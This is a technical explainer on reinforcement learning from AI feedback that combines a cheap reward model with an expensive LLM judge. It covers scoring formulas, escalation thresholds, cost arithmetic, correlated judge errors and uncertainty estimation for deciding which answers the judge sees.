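# Combining a cheap reward model with an expensive judge in reinforcement learning from AI feedback

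## Why combine a cheap reward model with an expensive judge?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on scores that another AI system gives its answers. It descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their choices. Human comparisons take time and money. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much. Their human evaluators also found models trained with the two kinds of feedback about equally good. For summarization, the evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model to the same baseline 73% of the time.

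In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a reward model or a judge usually scores the answers. A reward model is trained to take an answer, or a pair of answers, and return a number in one pass. A judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate answers, usually with written reasoning before the verdict. The reward model is fast but makes more mistakes on answers that differ from its training data. The judge is usually more accurate but far more expensive. Hybrid designs use the reward model for most of the scoring and limit the number of calls to the judge.

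### How scores train the policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic training loop. The language model being trained, called the policy, answers a batch of prompts. A scorer rates the answers, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The slightly changed policy then answers the next batch. Preference training usually also penalizes the policy for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the starting model.

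A short program can score answers to a mathematics problem with a known solution. Most requests to a chatbot have no such check, so reward models and judges supply the score instead. In the standard set-up, the policy receives only a number for each answer, and the text of any criticism the judge writes is not used in the update.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

A pointwise reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a score, r. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. The training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark on the better one. To get from pairs to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and gives the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2:

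$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If answer 1 scores 2 and answer 2 scores 1, the model gives answer 1 a 0.73 probability of being better. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer marked as better, so the loss is 0.31 if that is answer 1 and 1.31 if it is answer 2. When the model ranks a pair wrongly, training raises the better answer's score relative to the other's.

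Only the difference between scores matters in this formula. Adding 10 to every score for a given prompt changes no probability, so a 7 on one prompt is little evidence of a better answer than a 3 on another. A pairwise reward model avoids this problem because it takes both answers as input and directly estimates the difference between their scores, still in one pass.

Reward models learn from limited data and often pick up superficial cues. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) cite a result from RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers when their style is varied to mislead it. On the hard portion, a leading reward model with 8 billion parameters chose correctly 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Reinforcement learning magnifies such weaknesses because it moves the policy toward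 answers the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. This leads to over-optimization, in which the reward-model score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls.

### Why the judge is slow, and how much better it is

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the common formats for a judge. The judge can compare two answers and name a winner or a tie, or grade a single answer, and either prompt may include a reference solution. Lee and colleagues used a judge's grades directly as the reward during training. They asked the judge for a grade from 1 to 10 and averaged the ten possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used reinforcement learning both to train the judge and to train the policy on the judge's rewards.

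A judge needs more compute than a reward model because it writes out its reasoning. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token needs another pass through the network. A verdict after 1,000 tokens of reasoning therefore takes about 1,000 passes in sequence, while a reward model needs one. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that reward models take under 0.1 seconds per task and reasoning judges take over 10 seconds. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys published comparisons and reports ratios from about 5 to about 1,100. The lowest ratio compares running times and the highest compares numbers of output tokens, so the two are not directly comparable. The ratio for any real project depends on the judge's size and how much it writes.

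*Think Twice* (2025) notes that many modern systems compute rewards and policy updates in parallel, so a slow scorer need not delay training. However, running them in parallel does not reduce the amount of computation the scorer needs or what it costs.

An expensive judge improves accuracy much more on some subjects than on others. Xu and colleagues compared a pairwise reward model of 8 billion parameters with DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as the judge. On RM-Bench as a whole, the reward model was right 68.0% of the time and the judge 88.1%. The gap was much wider in mathematics (59.5% against 95.7%) and nearly vanished on safety questions (91.2% against 92.0%). Calling the judge on safety questions would therefore have improved accuracy very little, which is the basic case for choosing where to use it. However, the reward model had been trained on fewer than 7,000 pairs, and a better-trained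 one would presumably leave the judge less to correct.

A judge is not always the better scorer, either. Lambert observes that prompted and generative scorers tend to do worse than trained reward models on the standard tests, and *RLBFF* reports a reward model that matches or beats reasoning judges on several of them. A hybrid makes sense only if the judge beats the reward model on the prompts in question, and developers have to measure this before they build the hybrid.

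### Distilling the judge into a reward model

The oldest way to economize is to use the judge before training the policy instead of during it. Developers collect answers from several models, draw two answers per prompt, ask the judge which is better, and train a distilled reward model on the verdicts with the Bradley-Terry loss. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this standard practice. The judge's cost is fixed in advance, however long the policy trains, and Lee and colleagues point out that this can make even a very large judge affordable.

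A small reward model trained on a judge's verdicts loses some of the judge's skill. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on verdicts from a 14-billion-parameter judge. On RewardBench, another test of choosing between answers, the judge scored 83.9% and the small model, with plain distillation, scored 71.8%. On the hard portion of RM-Bench, the judge scored 52.1% and the small model 19.8%, but the small model did better than the judge on the easy portion, which suggests that it had learned to reward style. The small model reached 80.2% on RewardBench and 34.6% on the hard portion of RM-Bench when the judge also rewrote bad answers with minimal edits and graded how far apart the two versions were.

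Distillation also has a problem that Lee and colleagues call staleness. The reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote at the start. As the policy changes, its answers look less like that training set, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. In a summarization test that used the same small model as judge for both policies, human evaluators preferred the policy trained directly on the judge's grades to the one trained on a distilled reward model 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suspect that staleness and the loss in distillation both contributed, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

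### Advantages within a group of answers

The optimizer does not use raw scores. It uses advantages, which measure how much better an answer scored than the other answers to the same prompt. This removes the effect of easy and hard prompts and makes the updates less noisy. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, recommend a simple version for language models called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). The policy writes K answers to a prompt, and the advantage of answer i is its own score minus the average of the rest:

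$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Suppose four answers score 8, 5, 4 and 3. The first answer's advantage is its score minus the average of the other three, or 8 − 4 = 4. The same calculation gives the other answers advantages of 0, −1.33 and −2.67. The update makes the first answer more likely, leaves the second alone and makes the last two less likely.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method from DeepSeek, subtracts the average of the whole group from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The same four scores then become 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. The order is the same, but the division enlarges small differences in groups where the scores are close together.

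RLOO compares each answer's score with the average of the others in its group, so one wrong score changes every answer's advantage. If the reward model wrongly gives the last answer a 7 instead of a 3, the advantages become 2.67, −1.33, −2.67 and 1.33. The update then pushes the probability of the worst answer up and that of the second-best down, even though the second-best was scored correctly.

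Xu and colleagues use the fact that the RLOO formula also equals the average of the differences between answer i's score and each of the other scores. For the first answer in the example, these differences are 3, 4 and 5, and their average is again 4. A scorer that only compares pairs, whether a pairwise reward model or a judge, can therefore supply everything the update needs.

### Counting judge calls

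Liu and colleagues calculate the cost of scoring in a training run by multiplying the number of iterations, the prompts per iteration, the answers per prompt, and the cost of one score. The table shows this cost for an invented run with 20,000 prompts, each used once. Its last column allows for judges' tendency to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt. Because of this tendency, Lee and colleagues query each pair in both orders and average the results.

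| Answers per prompt | Calls if the judge grades each answer | Calls if it compares each pair | Calls if it sees each pair in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80,000 | 120,000 | 240,000 |
| 8 | 160,000 | 560,000 | 1,120,000 |
| 16 | 320,000 | 2,400,000 | 4,800,000 |

At 10 seconds a call, the smallest number in the table, 80,000 calls, takes about nine days of judge time, and 240,000 calls take about 28 days. A reward model that takes 0.1 seconds per answer would grade the 80,000 answers in a little over two hours. Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total judge time. The number of comparisons also grows much faster than the number of grades, since going from 4 to 16 answers per prompt quadruples the grades but raises the number of pairs twentyfold, from 6 to 120.

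### Two ways to share the work

In one design, called a cascade, the reward model scores every sample, and a rule called the router selects some to escalate, or send to the judge. The judge's verdict then replaces the reward model's score in that update. The share of samples sent to the judge is the escalation rate. Liu and colleagues suggest escalating cases that are uncertain, high-stakes or top-ranked. Xu and colleagues escalate the pairs for which their reward model's uncertainty is highest.

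The alternative is relabeling, in which the reward model does all the scoring for a while. Then the judge labels a batch of fresh answers from the current policy, developers retrain the reward model on those labels, and training resumes. Relabeling directly addresses staleness, and Lee and colleagues mention it as a time-consuming remedy.

The two designs use the judge's verdicts differently. An escalated verdict corrects one score at full judge quality but has no effect on the next batch. A relabeled sample can improve every later score on similar answers, but only as far as a small model can learn from it, and the results of Zhou and colleagues show how much of the judge's knowledge can be lost in that step. The two designs could also be combined. Xu and colleagues describe feeding the escalated pairs back into the reward model as a natural extension of their method, though they did not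 try it.

### What a cascade costs and what it recovers

Every sample in a cascade pays for the reward model, and only the escalated ones pay for the judge:

average cost per sample = reward-model cost + escalation rate × judge cost

If the reward model takes 0.1 seconds per sample, the judge takes 10 seconds, and 10% of samples are escalated, the average is 1.1 seconds per sample, or 11% of the time needed to judge every sample. If the judge takes only 0.5 seconds, the average is 0.15 seconds, or 30% of the time needed to judge every sample. A cascade therefore saves the largest share of time when the judge is much slower than the reward model. The judge time in the formula must be the average over escalated samples, which can take longer to judge than typical ones, as Xu and colleagues found with their uncertain pairs.

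Low cost is easy to achieve by never calling the judge, so a measure of quality has to go with it. The recovered fraction is the share of the judge's lead over the reward model that a hybrid keeps:

recovered fraction = (hybrid score − reward-model score) ÷ (judge score − reward-model score)

Suppose three policies differ only in how they received their rewards. The one trained with the reward model scores 30 on some test, the one trained with the judge scores 40, and the hybrid scores 37. The recovered fraction is (37 − 30) ÷ (40 − 30), or 0.7. When the scores are accuracies on a fixed set of answers, escalating a random 20% of the samples to the judge should recover about 0.2, so a router is useful only if its recovered fraction is higher than the fraction of samples it escalates.

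The recovered fraction can mislead when the gap between the two scores is small. If the reward model scores 30 and the judge 31, a hybrid at 30.8 has a recovered fraction of 0.8, yet the whole gap might disappear in a second run. A high fraction on a fixed set of answers does not guarantee a high one after training. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which a moderately accurate reward model produced a better policy than a more accurate one. Calculating the fraction also requires a run with the judge on every sample, which is the expense a hybrid is meant to avoid.

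The recovered fraction also treats the judge's score as the target, and judges make mistakes. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. But when they showed it two similar answers and then swapped the order, its verdict was consistent in only 65% of cases. Two weaker judges preferred answers padded with repeated list items in 21 of 23 trials. Those models date from 2023, and DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger judge, still chose wrongly on about 12% of RM-Bench. "Judge quality" is therefore a reference point for comparing designs, and a hybrid with a recovered fraction of 1 may have copied the judge's errors. The recovered fraction is also meaningless when the reward model outscores the judge, because the denominator is negative. This happened on the chat questions in RewardBench, where the reward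 model of Xu and colleagues scored 95.8% and the judge 95.5%.

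## When is a second opinion from the judge worth its price?

A call to the judge is worthwhile when the harm from the errors it is likely to prevent would outweigh the price of the call. Chow published the basic rule in 1970 for programs that sort cases into two classes and may decline to decide. *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss* (Bartlett and Wegkamp, 2008) restates it with the example of tumor diagnosis, where a program can handle the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to an expert.

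Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1, a right one has a loss of 0, and passing the case on has a loss of d. If a case is positive with probability η, the expected loss is 1 − η for calling it positive, η for calling it negative, and d for passing it on. The program should choose the option with the lowest expected loss, so it should pass a case on when η lies between d and 1 − d. If d is above 0.5, it should never pass a case on, because even a coin flip is wrong only half the time. The rule does not require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when d is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, since both are above 0.8.

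### Two thresholds for a calibrated reward model

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, apply this reasoning to answers from language models. A cheap scorer gives each answer a score W between 0 and 1, and an expensive one can determine whether the answer is right. In a cascade these are the reward model and the judge. The system can accept an answer, reject it, or escalate it and follow the judge's verdict. The best policy minimizes this sum:

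$$\Pr[\text{escalate}] + \lambda_1 \Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}] + \lambda_2 \Pr[\text{reject} \mid \text{right}]$$

The first term is the escalation rate, so one judge call has a weight of 1. λ1 weights the share of wrong answers that the system accepts, and λ2 weights the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's verdict counts as the truth.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that if W is calibrated, a policy with two thresholds is optimal. Calibration here means that if the reward model gives a group of answers a score of 0.7, the judge would find 70% of them right. The system rejects answers below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and escalates the rest. The lowest possible cost per answer is then

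$$V = \text{average of}\ \min\left(1,\ \lambda_1\,\frac{1-W}{\alpha_0},\ \lambda_2\,\frac{W}{\alpha_1}\right)$$

where α0 is the share of answers that are wrong and α1 the share that are right. The terms in parentheses are the costs of escalating, accepting and rejecting an answer with score W. Escalating costs 1. Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − W, and rejecting is a mistake with probability W. The formula divides by α0 and α1 because λ1 and λ2 are prices on error rates, and a single mistake changes a rate more when answers of that kind are rare. The policy takes the smallest of the three costs for each answer, and V is the average of these smallest costs over all answers. Setting the cost of escalating equal to each of the others gives a lower threshold of α1/λ2 and an upper threshold of 1 − α0/λ1.

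Suppose that half the answers are wrong (α0 = α1 = 0.5) and that both weights are 2. A mistake of either kind then counts as much as 4 judge calls (2 ÷ 0.5), and the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.75. The table compares three reward models under these conditions.

| Scores from the reward model | Escalation rate | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for half of the answers, 0.9 for the other half | 0% | 0.40 |
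| 0.1 for 40%, 0.5 for 20%, 0.9 for 40% | 20% | 0.52 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 100% | 1.00 |

All three are perfectly calibrated, but they differ in sharpness, which is how often the scores lie near 0 or 1. The last one gives no information about any particular answer, so the system has to send every answer to the judge.

Poor calibration can do more damage than poor sharpness. Suppose the first reward model still gives only scores of 0.1 and 0.9, but its confident decisions are right 70% of the time instead of 90%. The system escalates no answers, and the expected loss from mistakes is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 per answer, more than the price of sending every answer to the judge.

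If both weights are 1, the loss from a mistake equals the price of two judge calls, and the thresholds meet at 0.5. Escalating then never beats deciding without the judge, because the better of accepting and rejecting is wrong at most half the time, so its expected loss is at most the price of one call. This is the earlier limit of d = 0.5 in different units. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a cascade makes sense only if the loss from a mistake exceeds the price of two judge calls.

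The range of scores to escalate need not be centered on 0.5. If 90% of the answers are right and both weights are again 2, the thresholds move to 0.45 and 0.95. The system should then escalate an answer with a score of 0.9 and reject one with a score of 0.4. A router that escalated only scores near 0.5 would escalate the second answer but not the first.

The same scheme works for comparisons between two answers, with W as the Bradley-Terry probability that answer 1 beats answer 2. Accepting then means ranking answer 1 first, and rejecting means ranking answer 2 first. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 correspond to a score difference of about 1.1 in either direction, so pairs whose scores differ by less than that would go to the judge. The whole scheme assumes that the reward model's probabilities are calibrated.

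### Learning the thresholds during use

Developers rarely have a calibrated reward model or know what a mistake costs in judge calls. Kiyani and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification (SSV), that needs neither. The developer chooses a target for the share of wrong answers the system may accept and another for the share of right answers it may reject. The algorithm then adjusts both thresholds as answers arrive:

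1. The reward model scores the answer.
2. If the score lies between the thresholds, the judge checks the answer. If it lies outside them, the algorithm usually accepts or rejects the answer without a check, but with a small probability it sends even this confident case to the judge.
3. If the judge has checked the answer, its verdict decides the outcome.
4. The verdict also moves a threshold. A wrong answer raises the accept threshold if its score was above it and lowers the threshold slightly if not. A right answer lowers the reject threshold if its score was below it and raises the threshold slightly if not.

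The sizes of these moves push the error rates toward their targets. Suppose the target for accepting wrong answers is 10%, the step size is 0.01, and the algorithm checks a random 10% of confident cases. Each wrong answer found above the accept threshold raises that threshold by 0.01 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 0.09, where dividing by 0.1 makes up for the nine in ten that the checks miss. Each wrong answer found between the two thresholds lowers the accept threshold by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If 10 of every 100 wrong answers score above the accept threshold and 90 fall between the two, the checks find one of the 10 on average, which raises the threshold by 0.09, and the other 90 lower it by 0.09 in total. The threshold therefore settles where 10% of wrong answers are accepted.

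Without the random checks, the judge would never see an answer that the algorithm accepted on the reward model's score alone. The accept threshold could then only fall, because the wrong answers above it, which should push it up, would go undetected. Random checks can also correct errors in the gradient when a policy learns from the scores, but in SSV they serve only as feedback.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both error rates stay below their targets plus a margin that shrinks as answers accumulate. The proof makes no assumptions about the answers, the reward model, or how they change over time, which suits reinforcement learning because the policy's answers keep changing. However, the margin can be wide. With random checks on 10% of confident cases, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and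 3 points after 100,000. The guarantee also covers only the average over all answers, so errors could still cluster in one subject.

### Results on MATH and Sudoku

Kiyani and colleagues tested SSV on MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, and on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers in both tests. The cheap scorer was DeepSeek-Chat, a language model prompted for a score between 0 and 1, so neither test used a one-pass reward model. The expensive check on MATH was GPT-4o prompted with the correct answer, which a judge of open-ended answers does not have. On Sudoku, it was a short program that compared each move with the solution.

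The error rates were much closer to their targets than the proof guarantees. With both targets at 5%, the final rates on MATH were between 4.3% and 5.3%. The savings depended on sharpness, or how far the cheap model's scores were from the midpoint. On the easier MATH problems the average distance was 0.467, out of a maximum of 0.5, and SSV came close to the accuracy of full checking with a fraction of the calls. On the hardest problems the average distance was 0.358, and SSV reached 60% accuracy with 2 GPT-4o calls per problem, while checking every answer with GPT-4o reached 63.5% with 2.8 calls.

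In the Sudoku test, the model proposed one digit at a time, and a single wrong digit often made the puzzle unsolvable. The table adds the recovered fraction to the published results.

| Target for both error rates | Puzzles solved | Expensive calls per puzzle | Share of full checking | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full checking | 44.2% | 5.32 | 100% | 1 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 | 54% | 0.90 |
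| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 | 39% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 | 23% | 0.51 |
| 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 | 13% | 0.08 |
| Cheap scorer only | 33.6% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

SSV kept 90% of the benefit of full checking with 54% of the calls, and 80% with 39%. At the loosest target, the calls helped little because the system accepted so many wrong digits that most puzzles failed anyway. The comparison with the last row is not exact, because the cheap-only system picked the highest-scoring of several candidates, while SSV took the first that passed.

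These experiments test answer checking and do not train a policy on the verdicts. Reinforcement learning turns each score into an advantage instead of accepting or rejecting the answer, and one wrong score changes the advantages of the whole group. We therefore cannot predict from a 5% error rate in accepting answers how much quality the trained policy would lose. The theorem supports the narrower conclusion that judge calls are most useful where a calibrated reward model is undecided.

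### When the judge is wrong as well

Even that conclusion depends on a judge that is always right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for a second model that makes mistakes of its own. The system should escalate a sample only if

P(judge is right) − P(reward model is right) > cost of the call

where the cost is in units of one error. Suppose the reward model has a 60% chance of being right on each of two samples. The judge has a 95% chance on the first, a mathematics problem, and a 60% chance on the second, a matter of taste. The reward model's confidence is the same in both cases, but a judge call improves the odds by 35 percentage points on the first and by nothing on the second.

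Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the first model's confidence is a sufficient guide if it ranks samples in the same order as this difference does, as it does, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on every sample. They identify three situations in which confidence can mislead. The second model may be a specialist, good at only some kinds of question. The labels may be noisy, so that no model can do better than chance on some samples. The data may have changed since training, so that the first model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy. All three could easily arise in reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The judge that Xu and colleagues used was much better than their reward model at mathematics but about equal to it on safety, people often disagree about which answer is better, and the policy's answers change during training.

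The table sorts 1,000 invented comparisons by whether each scorer picks the better answer. The reward model is right on 700 of them and the judge on 850.

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model right | 650 | 50 |
| Reward model wrong | 200 | 100 |

Escalation helps only in the 200 cases where the judge corrects the reward model. In 50 cases it replaces a right verdict with a wrong one. In the 650 cases where both are right and the 100 where both are wrong, it changes nothing. A router that could spot every mistake of the reward model would escalate 300 pairs and waste a third of the calls. It would still reach 90% accuracy, better than the judge alone, because it would keep the reward model's verdict on the 50 pairs that only the judge gets wrong. The recovered fraction would be 1.33.

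The fewer pairs both scorers get wrong, the higher this ceiling rises. If their errors were independent, both would fail on only 45 pairs, and a perfect router would reach 95.5% accuracy. If the judge failed only where the reward model also failed, both would be wrong on 150 pairs, and no router could beat the judge's 85%. Each scorer's accuracy is the same in all these cases, so a developer cannot use accuracy alone to predict how much a cascade can gain.

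Language models share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten judges on 1,133 pairs from RewardBench and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors, which made the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items; if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used HELM, a collection of standard benchmarks, and found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate was higher for more accurate models, and only about two percentage points higher for models from the same company.

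A router that relies on confidence may miss these cases. In a small test on difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both highly confident when they chose the same wrong answer (about 0.85 and 0.78 on average). This happened on only 12 questions, too few for a firm conclusion.

These studies compare large language models with one another, but a small reward model may fail on different samples than a judge does. A distilled reward model probably shares more of the judge's errors, because it learned from the judge's verdicts. Sending its doubtful cases to the same judge can fix errors that distillation introduced, but not the judge's own mistakes. A developer can fill in the table above with a few hundred samples that the reward model and the judge have both rated and people have checked.

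### The gain over random escalation

If a router escalated samples at random, accuracy would rise in a straight line from the reward model's level to the judge's. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for how far a router based on confidence rises above that line. It uses the AUROC, a measure of ranking quality. For a confidence score, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. For a cascade with two stages, the gain in accuracy, averaged over all escalation rates from 0 to 100%, is

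$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\left(\text{AUROC}_1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)-\pi_2(1-\pi_2)\left(\text{AUROC}_2-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here π1 and π2 are the accuracies of the reward model and the judge. The first AUROC term measures how well the reward model's confidence predicts whether the reward model is right, and the second measures how well that same confidence predicts whether the judge is right. A good router should escalate samples that are hard for the reward model and easy for the judge, so the first term should be high and the second low.

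If the accuracies are 70% and 85%, as in the table, and the first AUROC is 0.8 and the second 0.6, the average gain is 0.21 × 0.3 − 0.1275 × 0.1, or about 5 percentage points. If the second AUROC is also 0.8, the gain falls to about 2.5 points, even though the reward model's confidence predicts its own errors just as well as before. The gain falls because that confidence now mostly reflects how hard a sample is for both the reward model and the judge, so the judge also gets many of the escalated samples wrong.

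Bouchard confirmed the effect with simulated confidence scores for models answering benchmark questions. The AUROC for the first model's own answers was 0.90 in every simulation. On MATH, as the scores increasingly reflected general difficulty, the AUROC for the later models' answers rose from 0.67 to 0.93. The gain over random escalation fell from 3.9 points to −1.1, so random escalation would have been better.

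As a remedy, Jitkrittum and colleagues propose training the router to predict the difference between the two models instead of the first model's errors. Bouchard tried both targets on five benchmarks with routers that read the question and the first model's answer. Predicting the difference raised the cascade's gain over the best single model at the same cost from 4.7 to 7.3 points on a coding benchmark and from 2.1 to 3.5 on MATH. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gain did not change. Training such a router requires samples for which developers know whether each model was right, so they have to pay to run the expensive model on all of them.

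### Whether a third stage helps

A developer could also put a medium-sized judge between the reward model and the large judge. Bouchard shows that when the thresholds are optimal, the expected gain in accuracy per unit of extra cost is the same at every stage. If one stage had a higher gain, the system could escalate more samples there and fewer elsewhere, and become more accurate at no extra cost.

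In practice, the third stage added almost nothing. Bouchard selected cascades from eight language models on the five benchmarks, using nine confidence measures. Two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same cost by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing three, four or five models gave no improvement over two-model cascades in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. Part of the reason is that longer cascades have more settings to choose, and the settings that look best on one sample of questions may do worse on another.

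A third stage added between 0.44 and 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks when Bouchard simulated confidence scores that had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only whether the current model was right. The gains disappeared once the scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared. The real confidence scores had much lower AUROCs, between 0.63 and 0.80. Bouchard's models answered questions rather than rating answers, so the numbers may differ for judges, but improving the confidence scores looks like a safer way to improve results than adding stages to the cascade.

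### Choosing among several cheap scorers

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes an algorithm, Online Multi-Verifier Verification (OMVV), that learns which of several cheap scorers to use, rather than adding stages. OMVV gives each scorer a weight and its own pair of SSV thresholds. For each answer, it picks one scorer at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses that scorer's thresholds to accept, reject or escalate the answer. As before, random checks supply feedback on confident cases.

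After each answer, the algorithm reduces every scorer's weight according to its cost. If the expensive check produces a verdict, the algorithm also penalizes the scorer it used according to how far that scorer's score was from the truth. Rarely used scorers receive few of these penalties, so the algorithm scales up each one to compensate. Hajihashemi and Shen prove that the average loss per answer, a weighted sum of cost and inaccuracy, approaches that of the best single scorer in the pool.

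The experiments used two small language models as OMVV's cheap scorers, one costing 10% and the other 20% as much as the expensive check. The questions came in alternating blocks of easy and hard ones, and the target for both error rates was 20%. On MATH, OMVV solved 73.3% of the problems at an average cost of 0.31 expensive checks per answer, while SSV with the better of the two scorers solved 69.8% at a cost of 0.34. OMVV was also more accurate and cheaper on the other three datasets, and it met its error targets on all of them.

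SSV missed its targets badly in the same tests. On MATH it accepted 77% of wrong answers with one scorer and 58% with the other. The scorers were poor, giving even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83, and the stream had only 400 problems with five answers each. SSV's proof allows a very wide margin of error on a stream that short. A cascade that starts with a weak reward model may therefore need many judge verdicts before its thresholds are reliable.

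It is less clear how much of OMVV's improvement came from choosing between scorers. OMVV did shift toward the larger scorer on hard problems, and on MATH its probability of using the smaller one fell from 0.55 on easy problems to 0.19 on hard ones. But it also combined each score with the share of the model's other answers to the same question that agreed with the current one, a signal the SSV runs lacked. When Hajihashemi and Shen alternated easy and hard problems one by one, too fast for the weights to adjust, OMVV still solved 72.5% on MATH, about the same as with blocks of 100. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the agreement signal, which is easy to compute for answers that end in a number or a name but much harder to define for an essay or a piece of advice.

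## How does a reward model's uncertainty decide what the judge sees during training?

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of a cascade inside reinforcement learning (October 2025, then the NeurIPS 2025 main track). For each pair of answers, their reward model estimates how much better the first is than the second and how unfamiliar the pair is. If the unfamiliarity is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two answers, and its verdict replaces the reward model's preference estimate in that policy update.

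### Why the reward model compares pairs

Uncertainty is hard to define for a pointwise reward model, because Bradley-Terry training fixes its scores only up to a constant for each prompt. For example, one reward model might score two answers 5 and 4, while another trained on the same data scores them 1 and 0. Both models score the first answer one point higher than the second, yet the standard deviation of the first answer's score across the two models is 2.8, which looks like strong disagreement. Xu and colleagues point out that high variance in an ensemble (a set of models trained for the same task) can reflect either real uncertainty or merely different constants.

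The constant never appears in a pairwise reward model. The model does ordinary classification, so developers can measure its uncertainty with established methods for classifiers.

*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, avoids the problem in another way, by adding a term to the training loss that pushes the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Both models in the example would then give scores of 0.5 and −0.5. A developer could also measure how much an ensemble disagrees about the difference between two answers instead of about each score. Either option would take less computation than a pairwise model, which has to read every pair. Xu and colleagues run each pair in both orders and average the results, which cancels any preference for the first or second position. A group of 4 answers therefore takes 12 passes instead of 4, and a group of 16 would take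 240 instead of 16.

### Measuring distance from the training data

To estimate unfamiliarity, Xu and colleagues use a spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP), a method from earlier research on classifiers. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt and both answers. Its internal state at the last token, a list of 4,096 numbers called h, serves as a summary of the pair.
2. A fixed random transformation turns h into 4,096 features, φ(h). Pairs with similar summaries get similar features, and pairs with very different summaries get features that barely overlap.
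3. A trained linear layer turns the features into a raw preference, g.
4. After training, one more pass through the training data builds a matrix, Σ, which records how well those data cover each direction in the space of features.

The uncertainty of a new pair is then

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

where q<sub>i</sub> is the model's probability that the first answer is better in training pair i. Xu and colleagues set λ to 10 and τ to 0.001. Each training pair adds to the sum in the direction of its own features. The more training pairs lie in a direction, the smaller Σ is there, and the lower the uncertainty of a new pair in that direction.

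In a simplified case, a new pair has the same features as 100 training pairs on which the model was undecided (q = 0.5) and no overlap with the others. The features have a length of about 1, so φᵀΣφ is 1 ÷ (0.001 + 100 × 0.25), or 0.04, and u is 1.18. With 40 such training pairs, u would be 1.41, and with none it would be about 100. Real values varied much less. On RewardBench, u was below 1.45 for about 98% of pairs and below 1.30 for 57%.

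Spectral normalization limits how much a layer can stretch the distances between its inputs. It is meant to make distances between summaries reflect real differences between pairs. Xu and colleagues applied it to only one linear layer near the end of the network, so the rest of the network has no such limit.

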